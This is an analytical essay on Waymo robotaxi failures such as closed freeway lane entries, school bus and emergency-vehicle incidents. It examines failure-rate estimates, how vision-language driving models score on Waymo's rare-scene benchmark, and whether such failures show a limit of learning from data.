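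Stopping unexpectedly can also cause crashes. Waymo's figures include crashes in which another driver hits its stopped car, but not those in which nothing touches it, such as when a driver swerves around a stationary robotaxi and hits a cyclist. IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. That is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate comes from 13 crashes, and its uncertainty range just includes no difference. Waymo's figures show 48% fewer injuries than for human drivers in front-to-rear crashes, compared with 96% fewer in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

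The lack of collisions in closed lanes is weak evidence that entering them is safe. If each entry had a one-in-four chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 4% chance of no collisions in 11 entries. The chance would be higher if several cars entered the same work zone, since none of them would hit anything if it were empty.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than average drivers would have had. It would take a great many delayed ambulances to do as much harm as those crashes would have, and that is probably true even if the real number is half Waymo's estimate. But nobody adds up the delays, and an average over past miles may be a poor guide to what will happen in the next citywide power cut.

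### A rate for closed-lane entries

The rate of the autumn entries is the easiest failure rate to estimate, because Waymo gave NHTSA a count and dates. There were 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November 2026. If the fleet was driving 6 million miles a week, it covered about 34 million miles in that time, or one entry per 3.1 million miles. If it was still driving 5 million miles a week, the rate was one per 2.6 million miles.

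But a car can enter a closed freeway lane only when it is on a freeway or about to join one, so how common this failure is depends almost entirely on the share of Waymo's miles driven on freeways. Waymo hasn't published that share.

| Share of miles on freeways | Freeway miles per entry | Time for a person who drives 5,000 freeway miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62,000 | 12 years |
| 5% | 156,000 | 31 years |
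| 10% | 312,000 | 62 years |
| 20% | 623,000 | 125 years |

The freeway share was probably small, because Waymo's California rides averaged only 4.25 miles in the summer quarter, which is short for a freeway trip, and freeway access was returning gradually. A person who made this error at Waymo's rate would enter one closed lane in a lifetime of driving if the share was 10%, but several if it was 2%, which most drivers would probably find alarming.

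The entries weren't independent either. If the three near Burlingame on 5 November happened at one closure and the three on 9 November at another, the 11 entries came from at most seven closures. Seven closures would mean one misread closure per 4.9 million miles, or per 490,000 freeway miles if the freeway share was 10%. The number of entries is the right measure of danger to road crews, since each car that enters adds to it, but the number of closures is the better measure of how often the software misreads one. With only seven closures, the true rate could be half this estimate or more than twice it by chance alone.

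The choice of dates also exaggerates the rate, because the 40 days presumably start with the first entry and end with the last. Holt reported that Waymo's cars were back on freeways on 29 July. Counting from then gives 104 days, which cuts the daily rate by more than half if there were no entries in August or September. But if the cars hardly used freeways during those months, the extra days should have little effect on the estimate.

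Miles driven are also a rough measure of how many closures the cars passed, since a car operating at night may encounter several on a single trip.

### How often do people do these things?

Neither Waymo nor IIHS compares robotaxis with human drivers on blocking emergency vehicles, entering closed roads or driving into floodwater. Their figures for human drivers come from police crash records, which don't include a driver who strays behind a line of cones and gets out without crashing.

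Human drivers also fail in all three ways, and some drove into the same November flood in San Francisco as the Waymos. We can't calculate a rate from such anecdotes, but the lack of news coverage doesn't show that human drivers rarely fail like this.

The Austin school bus cameras come closest to a fair comparison because they record every vehicle that passes a stopped bus, although Waymo's share of the traffic is unknown. A city could collect similar data for emergency crews by fitting cameras to fire engines and logging every vehicle that delays one by more than, say, ten seconds. It would also need to know robotaxis' share of traffic on those streets.

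The Oak Cliff blockage and the San Francisco power cut showed that a benchmark would need to record how long each blockage lasted and how many happened at once, as well as how often they happened.

### What reaches the public

Press reports give some failures too much attention and miss others. An empty car with a company's name on it makes a better video than a confused human driver, so robotaxis probably get far more coverage for the same mistake. The press rarely covers dull failures. During the San Francisco power cut, the city's transport agency logged 42 incidents, while Waymo counted 1,593 stops, though many of those stops may not have bothered anyone.

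The same problem affects attempts to build a general record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that relies heavily on press coverage. The database includes near misses and software faults as well as crashes, so it is one of the few sources that could capture odd behaviour. The study calculated 1.67 driving incidents per million autonomous miles between December 2020 and November 2024. That implies about 39 incidents in four years, whereas San Francisco's fire department tracked 55 episodes in six months of 2023. The study also divided incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. For human drivers, it gave a figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. That rate measures something different from the incident rate, and the study cautioned against reading much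 into the comparison.

Jang's much larger study used a language model to assign a crash type to each of 2,450 crashes, based on descriptions that companies reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2026. For the comparison with human drivers, it used the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, mainly the 576 with no human driver on board. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share. These figures describe the mix of crashes and don't show how often automated cars crash. Because the comparison needs no mileage data, the study could include every operator.

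Its categories describe how vehicles collide, not what the software got wrong. The crash in Austin on 8 May 2026 happened after a Waymo car lost sight of a police officer, but these categories would group it with thousands of other junction collisions.

Even studies that cover all robotaxi companies mostly reflect Waymo's crashes. Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison. Its share was 99.8% under a stricter definition that excludes any report listing a human operator, even a remote one, because Cruise reported its driverless cars as having "remote" operators. Other companies publish little or no driverless mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concluded that it is impossible to know how common crashes are for their vehicles.

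The companies also write the descriptions that researchers depend on. Teoh and colleagues found passages blacked out in nearly all the descriptions they read, and some were blacked out completely. Jang compared the descriptions with the tick-box fields in the same reports. The fields named a police agency in 512 crashes, but 237 of those crashes had descriptions that didn't mention the police or give any other sign that the crash was serious enough to report. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The language model, working from the company's description, identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

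## Do driving models with broader knowledge handle unusual scenes better?

Several of Waymo's failures, such as treating a rolling roadblock as slow traffic to overtake, seem to reflect a lack of common sense. Driving logs contain few scenes like that, but the internet has plenty of text and pictures about fires, floods and police. If a lack of common sense is the problem, a model trained on much of the internet should do better. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only modestly support this idea.

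### From camera images to a path

Driving models with broader knowledge are mostly vision-language models, the type Waymo runs alongside its sensor fusion encoder. In a driving test, such a model typically receives camera images, the car's recent positions and speeds, a route command such as "go left", and written instructions. It can return a description of the scene, a decision such as "slow down", or a path, given as a list of positions for the next few seconds.

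*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to first answer yes or no to whether each type of object, such as an emergency vehicle or construction, affects its path. The model then explains why, chooses a speed and a manoeuvre, and writes out a position for each of the next five seconds.

A car can't wait for a vision-language model to write a paragraph before braking, so developers often pair the model with a faster planner. Waymo's world decoder receives input from both of the system's other networks, so it can presumably react to a pedestrian immediately and use the vision-language model's interpretation when that arrives.

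Another option is to run the slow model only when the scene needs it. *AgentMoT* (2026) describes a system that chooses between a fast planner, a language-based one, and one that predicts how the scene will develop. On 220 simulated routes, the system scored 89.7 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for the best single planner. The language-based planner was best at emergency braking but not at overtaking or merging.

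In one simulated episode, the system yielded to a police car approaching from behind. But a separate cue about the vehicle behind had triggered the query, bypassing the part of the system that normally decides when to ask. Remote assistance has the same weakness.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Most of these models are tested on the same dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which contains 4,021 20-second scenes from Waymo's driving logs. To show how rare unusual scenes are, the team searched 6.4 million miles of driving. An automatic filter kept about 0.1% of it, and people then rejected 70% of that as too ordinary. The categories include road closures, people in uniform directing traffic, emergency vehicles blocking the road, and flooded roads, much the same situations as in Waymo's recalls.

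For each scene, a planner produces a path for the five seconds after a critical moment. Trained raters have already scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. If the planner's path stays close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's score. At 25 mph or more, "close enough" after three seconds means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres forwards or backwards.

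Outside those limits, the score falls quickly. If *s* is the rated path's score and *r* is the planner's distance from that path divided by the limit, the planner gets *s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1). At that moment, a path 1.2 metres to the side of a perfect one would score 6.3, and a path 1.5 metres to the side would score 3.2. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and can't fall below 4.

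Rowe and colleagues report that the path the recorded car took scores 8.13 on average on the public validation scenes. They called it the expert path, but Waymo's own software was driving in some of the recordings. A planner that scores a little over 8 is therefore about as good as the recorded drive by this measure, which is of little use for comparing planners at that level.

### Scores with and without language

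The highest published score on the hidden test scenes appears to be 8.135. Seo and Joa (2026) reached it in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* with Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. But *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 8.110 without a language model. Its planner proposes 64 paths from a coarse view of the scene, then examines the image in full detail along each path before ranking them. The difference of 0.025, on a scale from 4 to 10, is too small to attribute to the use of language.

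Sun and colleagues also compared their planner with earlier ones. The best language-based planner in their comparison was DriveMA, which chooses a simple manoeuvre in words before it plans a path.

| Planner | Uses a language model | All test scenes | Construction scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGDriver | No | 8.110 | 8.768 |
| DriveMA | Yes | 8.075 | 8.595 |
| RAP (two models combined) | No | 8.043 | 8.694 |
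| NTR | No | 7.998 | 8.949 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 | 8.360 |

But GGDriver also has some broad knowledge, because it starts from an image network trained on a large, general collection of pictures. The comparison therefore tests the value of language more than the value of training on many kinds of pictures.

Language seemed to help on the hardest scenes. In May, before GGDriver, *DriveMA* (2026) reported a score of 7.25 for its smaller model on "Spotlight", a set of scenes that Waymo selected by hand. Four planners without language scored between 6.41 and 7.09.

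Rowe and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by changing one part of the training at a time. On the validation scenes, a general vision-language model with no driving training scored 5.59, and a version with more than twice as many parameters scored 5.40. The smaller model scored 7.94 after training on driving data without written explanations, and 8.12 after training on driving data with them. *NativeDrive* (2026) reports a gain of 0.11 on the test scenes over a version of its model that outputs only actions.

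Broad knowledge is therefore not enough on its own to plan a path. The explanations in Poutine's training data came from a much larger model, which the researchers had shown the path the car went on to take, so it only had to explain a good answer rather than find one. The trained model scored 8.08 when it wrote out its own reasoning before planning, slightly lower than when it didn't. Language may be more useful during training than during driving. But both versions started from the same general model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the internet data contributed.

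### Road works

In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, four of the five planners without language scored higher on construction scenes than the best language-based one. This is surprising because common sense should help a model at road works, where cones and signs give information that the stored map doesn't contain.

*WorkDrive* (2026) suggests that one reason is that road works change or remove the lane markings, permanent signs and road shape that models normally rely on. A language model may still describe the scene correctly, but an instruction like "keep left of the cones" doesn't give the planner exact coordinates. Training data is also scarce. According to *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025), the first dataset designed for driving through road works has 1,186 scenarios. It records the paths drivers took but doesn't explain why they took them.

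The construction scores are also weak evidence about Waymo's closed-lane entries. Every planner in the comparison scored higher on construction scenes than on the whole test, so those scenes may be relatively easy. In many of them, following the car in front may be enough. The freeway scenes in Waymo's dataset mostly involve other drivers cutting in, so few are likely to show a car approaching an empty, coned-off lane at 65 mph.

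### Reasoning in words before acting

Alpamayo plans its path partly from the text it has just written. Seo and Joa added a control that strengthens or weakens the text's influence on the path without retraining the model. They tested it in a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives and updates the camera view as the car moves. The car passed the test in a scene if it stayed on the road and caused no collision for ten seconds.

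Without the written reasoning, the car passed 243 of 300 scenes and caused 21 collisions. With the reasoning at normal strength, it passed 252 and caused 13. When the control adjusted the strength at each planning step, the car passed 262 and caused 7. The reasoning probably helped, but the nine-scene gain from 243 to 252 could easily be due to chance.

In another test, which only compared the planned paths with the recorded ones, the reasoning made the plans slightly worse. Removing it cut the error by 3.3%, and halving its influence cut the error by 10.3%.

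Two of Seo and Joa's examples show how reasoning can mislead a planner. In one, the text called for a lane change that the scene didn't allow, and the car followed it off the recorded path. In the other, the text was correct, but the planned path still ran far ahead of the recorded one. Checking the text for errors would have caught only the first failure. Seo and Joa also cite earlier work in which fewer than half of a driving model's written explanations matched the scene.

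In the simulator, Alpamayo made a new plan only every 2.5 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers about 73 metres in that time, nearly twice the gap between cones on a freeway. The researchers may have chosen this interval to save computing, so it doesn't measure how fast the model could run. GGDriver takes 69 milliseconds per plan on a data-centre chip, and a car at the same speed travels about 2 metres in that time.

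### Correct facts, unchanged driving

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, tested whether a planner drives better when it receives a vision-language model's description of the scene. They left an existing planner unchanged and trained the vision-language model to list facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and the gap to the vehicle ahead. They then gave these facts to two learned components that help choose the path, but found no detectable benefit in either.

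A simple rule did better. It rejected or shortened any path that contradicted a fact the model had stated, and it raised the planner's score on a set of difficult scenes by 2.4 points out of 100. To check that the facts mattered, the researchers also changed the paths in the same scenes without using the facts. The rule beat this control by 2.0 points, but that margin could be due to chance. When they replaced the model's facts with exact ones from maps and annotations, the margin grew to 3.6 points and was unlikely to be due to chance.

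Correct facts can therefore improve driving, but the model made too many mistakes. Before a final round of training on its most common errors, it missed about a third of the red lights in real images, and in one real scene in five it reported a clear road where the car needed to stop. Some apparent reasoning errors are failures to detect what is in the scene, since a model that has learned what a red light means still has to detect that the light is red.

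Jain and colleagues found no extra benefit in rare scenes, where broad knowledge should help most. The model's facts were also less accurate there than in common scenes. A better method of choosing between paths and keeping successive plans consistent raised the score on difficult scenes from 41.2 to 51.8 without using any of those facts.

They also cite an experiment on an earlier Alpamayo model in which small changes to the camera images led to collisions while the written reasons stayed the same. An investigator who read only those reasons wouldn't have known that anything had changed.

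### What these tests can't show

A recorded scene doesn't react to the planner. If the planner's path would have made another driver brake or a firefighter jump back, the recording won't show it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay and says the company needs simulations in which the traffic responds.

Five seconds is also too short to capture many of the failures on the road. On 8 May in Austin, the car correctly stopped for an officer but moved off later, when it had lost sight of him. It would have scored well on a test that covered only the first five seconds. Such a test would also miss a car blocking an ambulance for three minutes or returning repeatedly to the same closed exit.

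The raters judged paths rather than outcomes, and a path can score well and still be dangerous. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a planner's path added any threat compared with the recorded one in 151 of Waymo's validation scenes. People judged that the path added a threat in 65% of scenes for the researchers' own rebuilt version of Poutine, and in 51% for RAP, which uses no language. Among the paths with the highest rater scores, 40% were judged to add a threat.

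Those percentages overstate the danger because the labellers counted every plausible threat, including poor-quality driving. For threats of collision alone, the figures were 17% for Poutine and 9% for RAP. The labels are also partly subjective, since people outside the project agreed with one another less than the researchers did. But the study casts doubt on whether a high rater score means safe driving, and it gives no evidence that the language-based planner was safer.

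The same study tested whether two general models could tell which paths, drawn as lines on a camera image, added a threat. Both were close to random, and one, a small version of ChatGPT, found only 8% of the dangerous paths. Another general model reached 83% accuracy after training on examples that people had labelled. Broad knowledge of what is dangerous apparently isn't enough for this task without specific training.

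Because the minimum score is 4, a planner can also get a high average despite failing dangerously in some scenes. One that scored 8.4 on 95 of 100 scenes and drove straight into the hazard in the other five would average 8.18, higher than any published test result.

A model can also score higher on public scenes because it has trained on them or its developers have tuned it to them. *SWIFT* (2026) reports 8.27 on the public validation scenes but 8.005 on the hidden test, and an early version of Poutine fell from 8.12 to 7.91. The hidden scenes may be harder, but the validation scenes and their ratings have been public long enough that later models may have trained on them. The hidden scores are the better guide because the test ratings are still secret.

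### What operators say about using these models

Waymo says its vision-language model gives the driving software "hints" about scenes far outside its normal training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. The company says such a model is too slow and imprecise to drive on its own. It hasn't published how often the hints are right or how often they change what a car does.

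Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car can't reload and try again. Waymo had found that a single network from sensor data to steering didn't meet its safety standard. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems of that type, which they say can reason in a humanlike way. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, because it has a long head start in testing and driving data.

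The August post also says that Waymo's onboard validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws. In principle, the layer could therefore reject a path into an empty closed lane, but only if it has data showing that the lane is closed. The experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that such a check can be no more reliable than the information it receives.

It is unclear whether a vision-language model was running during any of the failures that led Waymo to recall its cars. The cars involved probably had some version of one, because Waymo described the model as part of its driving system in December 2025, before the San Antonio flood, the Austin crash and all the reported closed-lane entries. But Waymo hasn't said when the smaller, onboard version reached the fleet or how much of the full model's ability to interpret rare scenes it kept. Waymo doesn't mention the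 recalls in its technical posts, or a vision-language model in the defect descriptions in its recall reports.

If the model was running, it might have missed the danger, detected it too late, or sent a correct hint that the planner gave too little weight. In San Antonio, the car had already detected that the water might be impassable, so the same hint from the model might have changed nothing. Waymo could find out which of these happened by checking what the model produced in the seconds before each failure and replaying the scene with that output removed or corrected.

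## Do these failures show a limit of learning from data?

Waymo could use its logs to find out why a particular car failed. Some researchers think they already know the general reason, which is that the software learns in a way that leaves it helpless in new kinds of scene, however far the cars drive. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Waymo's cars have driven far more than any person ever will.
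2. People cope with their first flood or rolling roadblock without having practised.
3. The cars still fail in such scenes.
4. So the cars lack something that people have and that more miles don't supply.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) equates the fleet's first 220 million driverless miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or about 880,000 miles per lifetime. The fleet was adding over 4 million miles a week, which is more than four lifetimes.

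### Who makes the argument

In February 2026 Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that no self-driving car can teach itself to drive "in 20 hours of practice, like a 17-year-old" (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*). The reason, according to *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), is that a system trained on a fixed set of data will meet situations that differ from that data. This "cannot be fixed by merely increasing the training set size", because real life always contains unseen cases and keeps changing.

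Philip Koopman reaches a similar conclusion from safety engineering. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that machine learning "has no common sense" and that catching enough rare cases to be acceptably safe is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all. In an older essay, *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also blames unusual circumstances that confuse learning algorithms.

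Missy Cummings and the roboticist Rodney Brooks put more weight on the cars' reliance on human help. Cummings said in Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026) that truly self-driving cars don't exist, because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, also pointed to the gig workers Waymo pays around $20 for tasks like closing a door a passenger left open. But he thinks Waymo "looks to have a shot at succeeding", and Koopman doesn't object to remote assistants if companies use them safely. So a person can accept the sceptical argument and still expect robotaxis to become a viable business.

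### Are the scenes rare?

In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA called things like flares and traffic cones "basic safety conditions", according to Claims Journal. In *As AI enters the real world*, Sullivan (2026) called construction "hardly a rare condition of highway driving" and Waymo's failure to handle it "a ridiculous engineering failure".

Waymo also knew that freeways would bring their own difficulties. When it began carrying passengers on them in November 2025, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, said that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

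If the scenes are common, the cars' failures are harder to excuse, but they don't clearly support the sceptics. A car that fails after thousands of examples may have a deep problem with learning, or its developer may have collected too few examples of the right kind, an ordinary mistake that more data would fix.

Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or near construction. This definition is useful for engineers, but he also holds that any mistake by a car without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case, so calling such a mistake an edge case doesn't explain it.

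Ordinary things can also combine in unusual ways. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, and the car can go once the way is clear. If the pole is loose, the person is a road worker, and the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training data will contain plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this combination. Thirty features that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations, so no fleet will encounter them all.

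### What 200 million miles contain

An event that happens once in 10 million miles should come up about 20 times in 200 million miles. If cars average 25 mph, that distance takes 8 million hours to drive. If each event lasts 30 seconds, all 20 together last ten minutes. When a model is trained to be right on average, getting those ten minutes wrong barely changes its average error.

Engineers can give the ten minutes extra weight in training and create variations in a simulator. But 20 recordings are also too few for a good test. Even if new software handled all 20 correctly, and none had been used to train it, engineers could be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 14% of such events. At 6 million miles a week, the fleet would need about eight months to collect another 20.

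So total mileage is a poor measure of how much a system could have learned about a rare event. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said less than 1% of her fleet's driving data is useful, according to Tech Brew (2026). Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly contain no grand prize, so a system that learned only from those tickets would have no reason to think one exists.

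How much this matters depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. In an invented example, a car meets a rare event once every 10,000 miles, so a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week meets 600 a week. The table shows what happens in this example if those 600 events are split equally among different numbers of kinds.

| Kinds of odd event | Each comes up once in | Kinds the fleet has never met after 200 million miles | Events of a never-met kind per week, after 200 million miles | The same, after 400 million miles |
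|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million miles | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10,000 | 100 million miles | 14% | 81 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 1 billion miles | 82% | 491 | 402 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion miles | 98% | 588 | 576 |

In the first two rows, a company that repairs each kind of failure as it appears will soon run out of new ones. In the last row, repairs hardly help, because nearly every odd event is still the first of its kind. A growing fleet can also meet more unfamiliar events each week even as it improves per mile. In the third row, a fleet that doubled its weekly mileage by the time it reached 400 million miles would meet about 800 a week instead of 491. Koopman thinks this sort of growth explains why edge cases have been in the news.

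Nobody knows which row best matches real streets, partly because what counts as a "kind" depends on the learner. A driver who understands flares, fire hoses, police tape and a weaving patrol car as signals to keep out has seen that kind of signal many times. A system that learns each one separately may have only a few examples of some and none of others. Driving more miles therefore provides data on a rare event only if the learner can connect that event to more common ones.

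People must be good at making such connections, because a driver who handles a very rare event well can't have learned how by practising it. Based on Waymo's figure for how far a person drives in a lifetime, fewer than one driver in ten would ever encounter an event that happens once in 10 million miles.

### Is the fault in the learned part?

The sceptical argument applies only to failures that come from learning, and some robotaxi failures clearly didn't. In the San Francisco power cut, the cars waited because Waymo had programmed them to check with its staff at dark traffic lights. Brooks thinks that check was a leftover debugging feature that the company should have dealt with before it had so many cars. More training data would not have fixed the shortage of staff to answer these requests or the batteries that went flat in the Presidio.

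The school bus failures are harder to classify. According to Waymo's filing, new predictions triggered an existing preference for clearing the way. The company changed that preference within weeks, so it looks more like a setting than something the system had learned. But the preference could also be wrong because of the data. If the training scenes almost never include a conflict between staying stopped for a bus and getting out of its way, the system has little chance to learn which matters more. The filing therefore doesn't rule out a failure of learning.

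Cummings suspects that the bus failures are linked to Waymo's shift from separate modules towards end-to-end learning, according to The Verge Today. The filing doesn't quite support her, because it describes one component's output causing an error in another, which is a typical failure of a modular system. She may still be right about the direction of Waymo's shift, because although the company rejects pure end-to-end designs, it recommends fewer and larger models that let data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. Koopman speculates that end-to-end training makes bad habits hard to remove. Engineers can edit a written rule directly, whereas changing a learned habit requires them to work out which data will change it.

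Cummings also told Physics Today that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", and gave the example of a language model that answers the same question differently each time. This seems a poor explanation for the robotaxi failures, because seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May, which looks much more like one consistent mistake than chance.

### Is a teenager a fair comparison?

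LeCun says a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours. Waymo's cars have driven for about 8 million hours, or 400,000 times as long. But a 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 87,000 hours, during which they watched things fall, flow and burn, and sat in the back of a car. If all of that counts as training, Waymo's cars have had about 90 times as much as the teenager.

LeCun argues for models that learn about the physical world as a child does, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* takes its headline from his argument. Some developers are trying a version of this for driving. *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Herau, 2026) describes training a model on millions of unlabelled dashcam clips, because people "build road intuition before they ever drive".

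Teenagers also learn from language and culture. Few people have driven into a flood, but many have heard that they shouldn't. The US National Weather Service has spent years repeating the slogan "Turn Around, Don't Drown" because people do drive into floods and drown. The second premise of the sceptical argument is therefore too strong. Many people cope with their first flood, but some don't, and those who cope may have heard a warning.

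LeCun's comparison is also unfair because it considers how fast people and self-driving cars learn, but not how well they drive afterwards. A person with 20 hours of practice is still a new driver, and new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. Waymo's cars are already better than the average human driver at avoiding crashes.

Waymo built its vision-language model on Gemini, which was trained on far more text than any teenager could read, yet experiments with such models have found only modest gains in unusual scenes. LeCun's explanation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) is that people have a mental model of the world that predicts what their actions will do, and they can use it to plan in situations they have never faced. He argues that a pure language model has no such planner, so developers have to train it for every situation it may encounter.

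Koopman describes a simpler ability that people have, which is noticing when they don't understand a scene. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, with what looked like enough room to drive between them. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down. Then he realised that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see. Noticing his own confusion was enough to avoid the accident. He wrote that machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly these cases.

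A car's failure to recognize when its predictions are unreliable may be easier to fix than a lack of common sense. LeCun expects future systems to predict how reliable their own predictions are, and Waymo's cars already do something similar whenever they request remote assistance. But it is hard to set the threshold for slowing down or asking for help. Cars that slowed for everything unusual would have made traffic even worse during the November flood in San Francisco.

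### Find it, repair it, repeat

Optimists expect companies to find and fix each type of failure until the remaining ones are too rare to matter, even if the cars lack common sense. Waymo calls its version of this process a "data flywheel". Automated systems search the fleet's driving for mistakes, other software labels the examples, engineers retrain the models, and the new version goes through simulation and a safety review before release. One of those systems, the Waymo Critic, evaluates millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation.

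Waymo accepts that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road", which is why it relies on simulation to encounter some of them first. This is a good approach for scenes that engineers can imagine or that arise when ordinary road users behave badly. It is less convincing for a rolling roadblock, which a simulator will probably produce only if someone thinks to include it. The Critic may have the same weakness. If it also classifies a weaving patrol car as slow traffic, it may not flag overtaking it as an error.

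The flywheel is a partial answer to Dupoux and colleagues, who object that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once they are in use and depend on experts to rebuild them. A robotaxi can't learn from its own mistake on the spot, as a person can. But a successful repair reaches every car in the fleet, whereas a person who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. The main weakness is that repairs can be slow. The first update came about four months after the Austin crash of 8 May.

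Billy Riggs, who is outside the company, told a local station that he saw the freeway ban as "an opportunity to continue improving a technology", WFTV reported. Hogan expects people to turn Waymos into "upstanding citizens" one recall at a time, though he adds that a million more what-ifs remain.

The record so far is mixed. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, which is what the optimists would predict. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into closed freeway lanes after earlier repairs, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Even real progress may not be enough. Koopman (2026) wrote in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that improvement comes easily "when you're 10x worse than you need to be".

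To confirm the optimists' case, Waymo would need to show that failures per encounter fall after each repair and stay low through later releases. Brooks would watch how often people have to intervene, which he considers the key measure for the business. In California last summer, remote staff helped with a stop about once every 200 miles. Reducing that to once every 2,000 miles while moving into new cities would be impressive. But a company can also lower the rate by setting its cars to request help less often, as Waymo did for dark traffic lights, so a lower rate is weak evidence of improvement unless failures fall too.

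Neither measure shows whether the cars are learning something general. To find out, engineers could leave one kind of scene, such as rolling roadblocks, out of training and test each new version on it. If later versions handled it better, the sceptics would have to explain how. If every kind of scene needed its own fix, the table's lower rows would be a real worry.

### Do other learning systems have the same problem?

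Critics think these failures do show a limit of learning from data. Marcus expected the same trouble with automated doctors, virtual assistants and home robots. LeCun told Manyika that language models also face a long tail of rare questions, and that a system which seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" when someone asks a version of a question it wasn't trained for. Cummings warns against using language models to control weapons or nuclear reactors.

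The inference is reasonable for systems whose tasks are hard in the same ways as driving. A home robot, for example, acts in a messy physical world, has to respond quickly, and can injure someone if it misreads a scene. It will also encounter unusual situations that its developers have few recordings of.

Many other systems don't share those features. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, by strangecosmos, quotes a former Tesla engineer, apparently Andrej Karpathy, who described a large gap between demonstration and product in driving, where the consequences of failure are too serious, but added that many jobs may not have that property. A program that writes code can run it, find the error and try again, which a car in traffic can't do.

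Learned systems can also handle some kinds of novelty. LeCun himself noted in February that AI excels at mathematics olympiads, which set new problems every year. He might reply that mathematics, unlike a street blocked by a fire engine, has written rules and answers that a machine can check. That is a fair reply, but it narrows his claim to learning about messy physical scenes from too few examples. Robotaxis would then be poor evidence about systems that do other work.

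Marcus wrote his essay aboard a Boeing 747 that flew on autopilot for most of a nine-hour flight, and he was glad it also had a human crew. Keeping a person in charge is the usual remedy for a system that may fail in unfamiliar situations, but people have limits too. Cummings measured people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator, and on average it dropped after about 20 minutes, even when they were doing the driving. Someone who only watches a machine that is nearly always right will probably find it even harder to notice an error.
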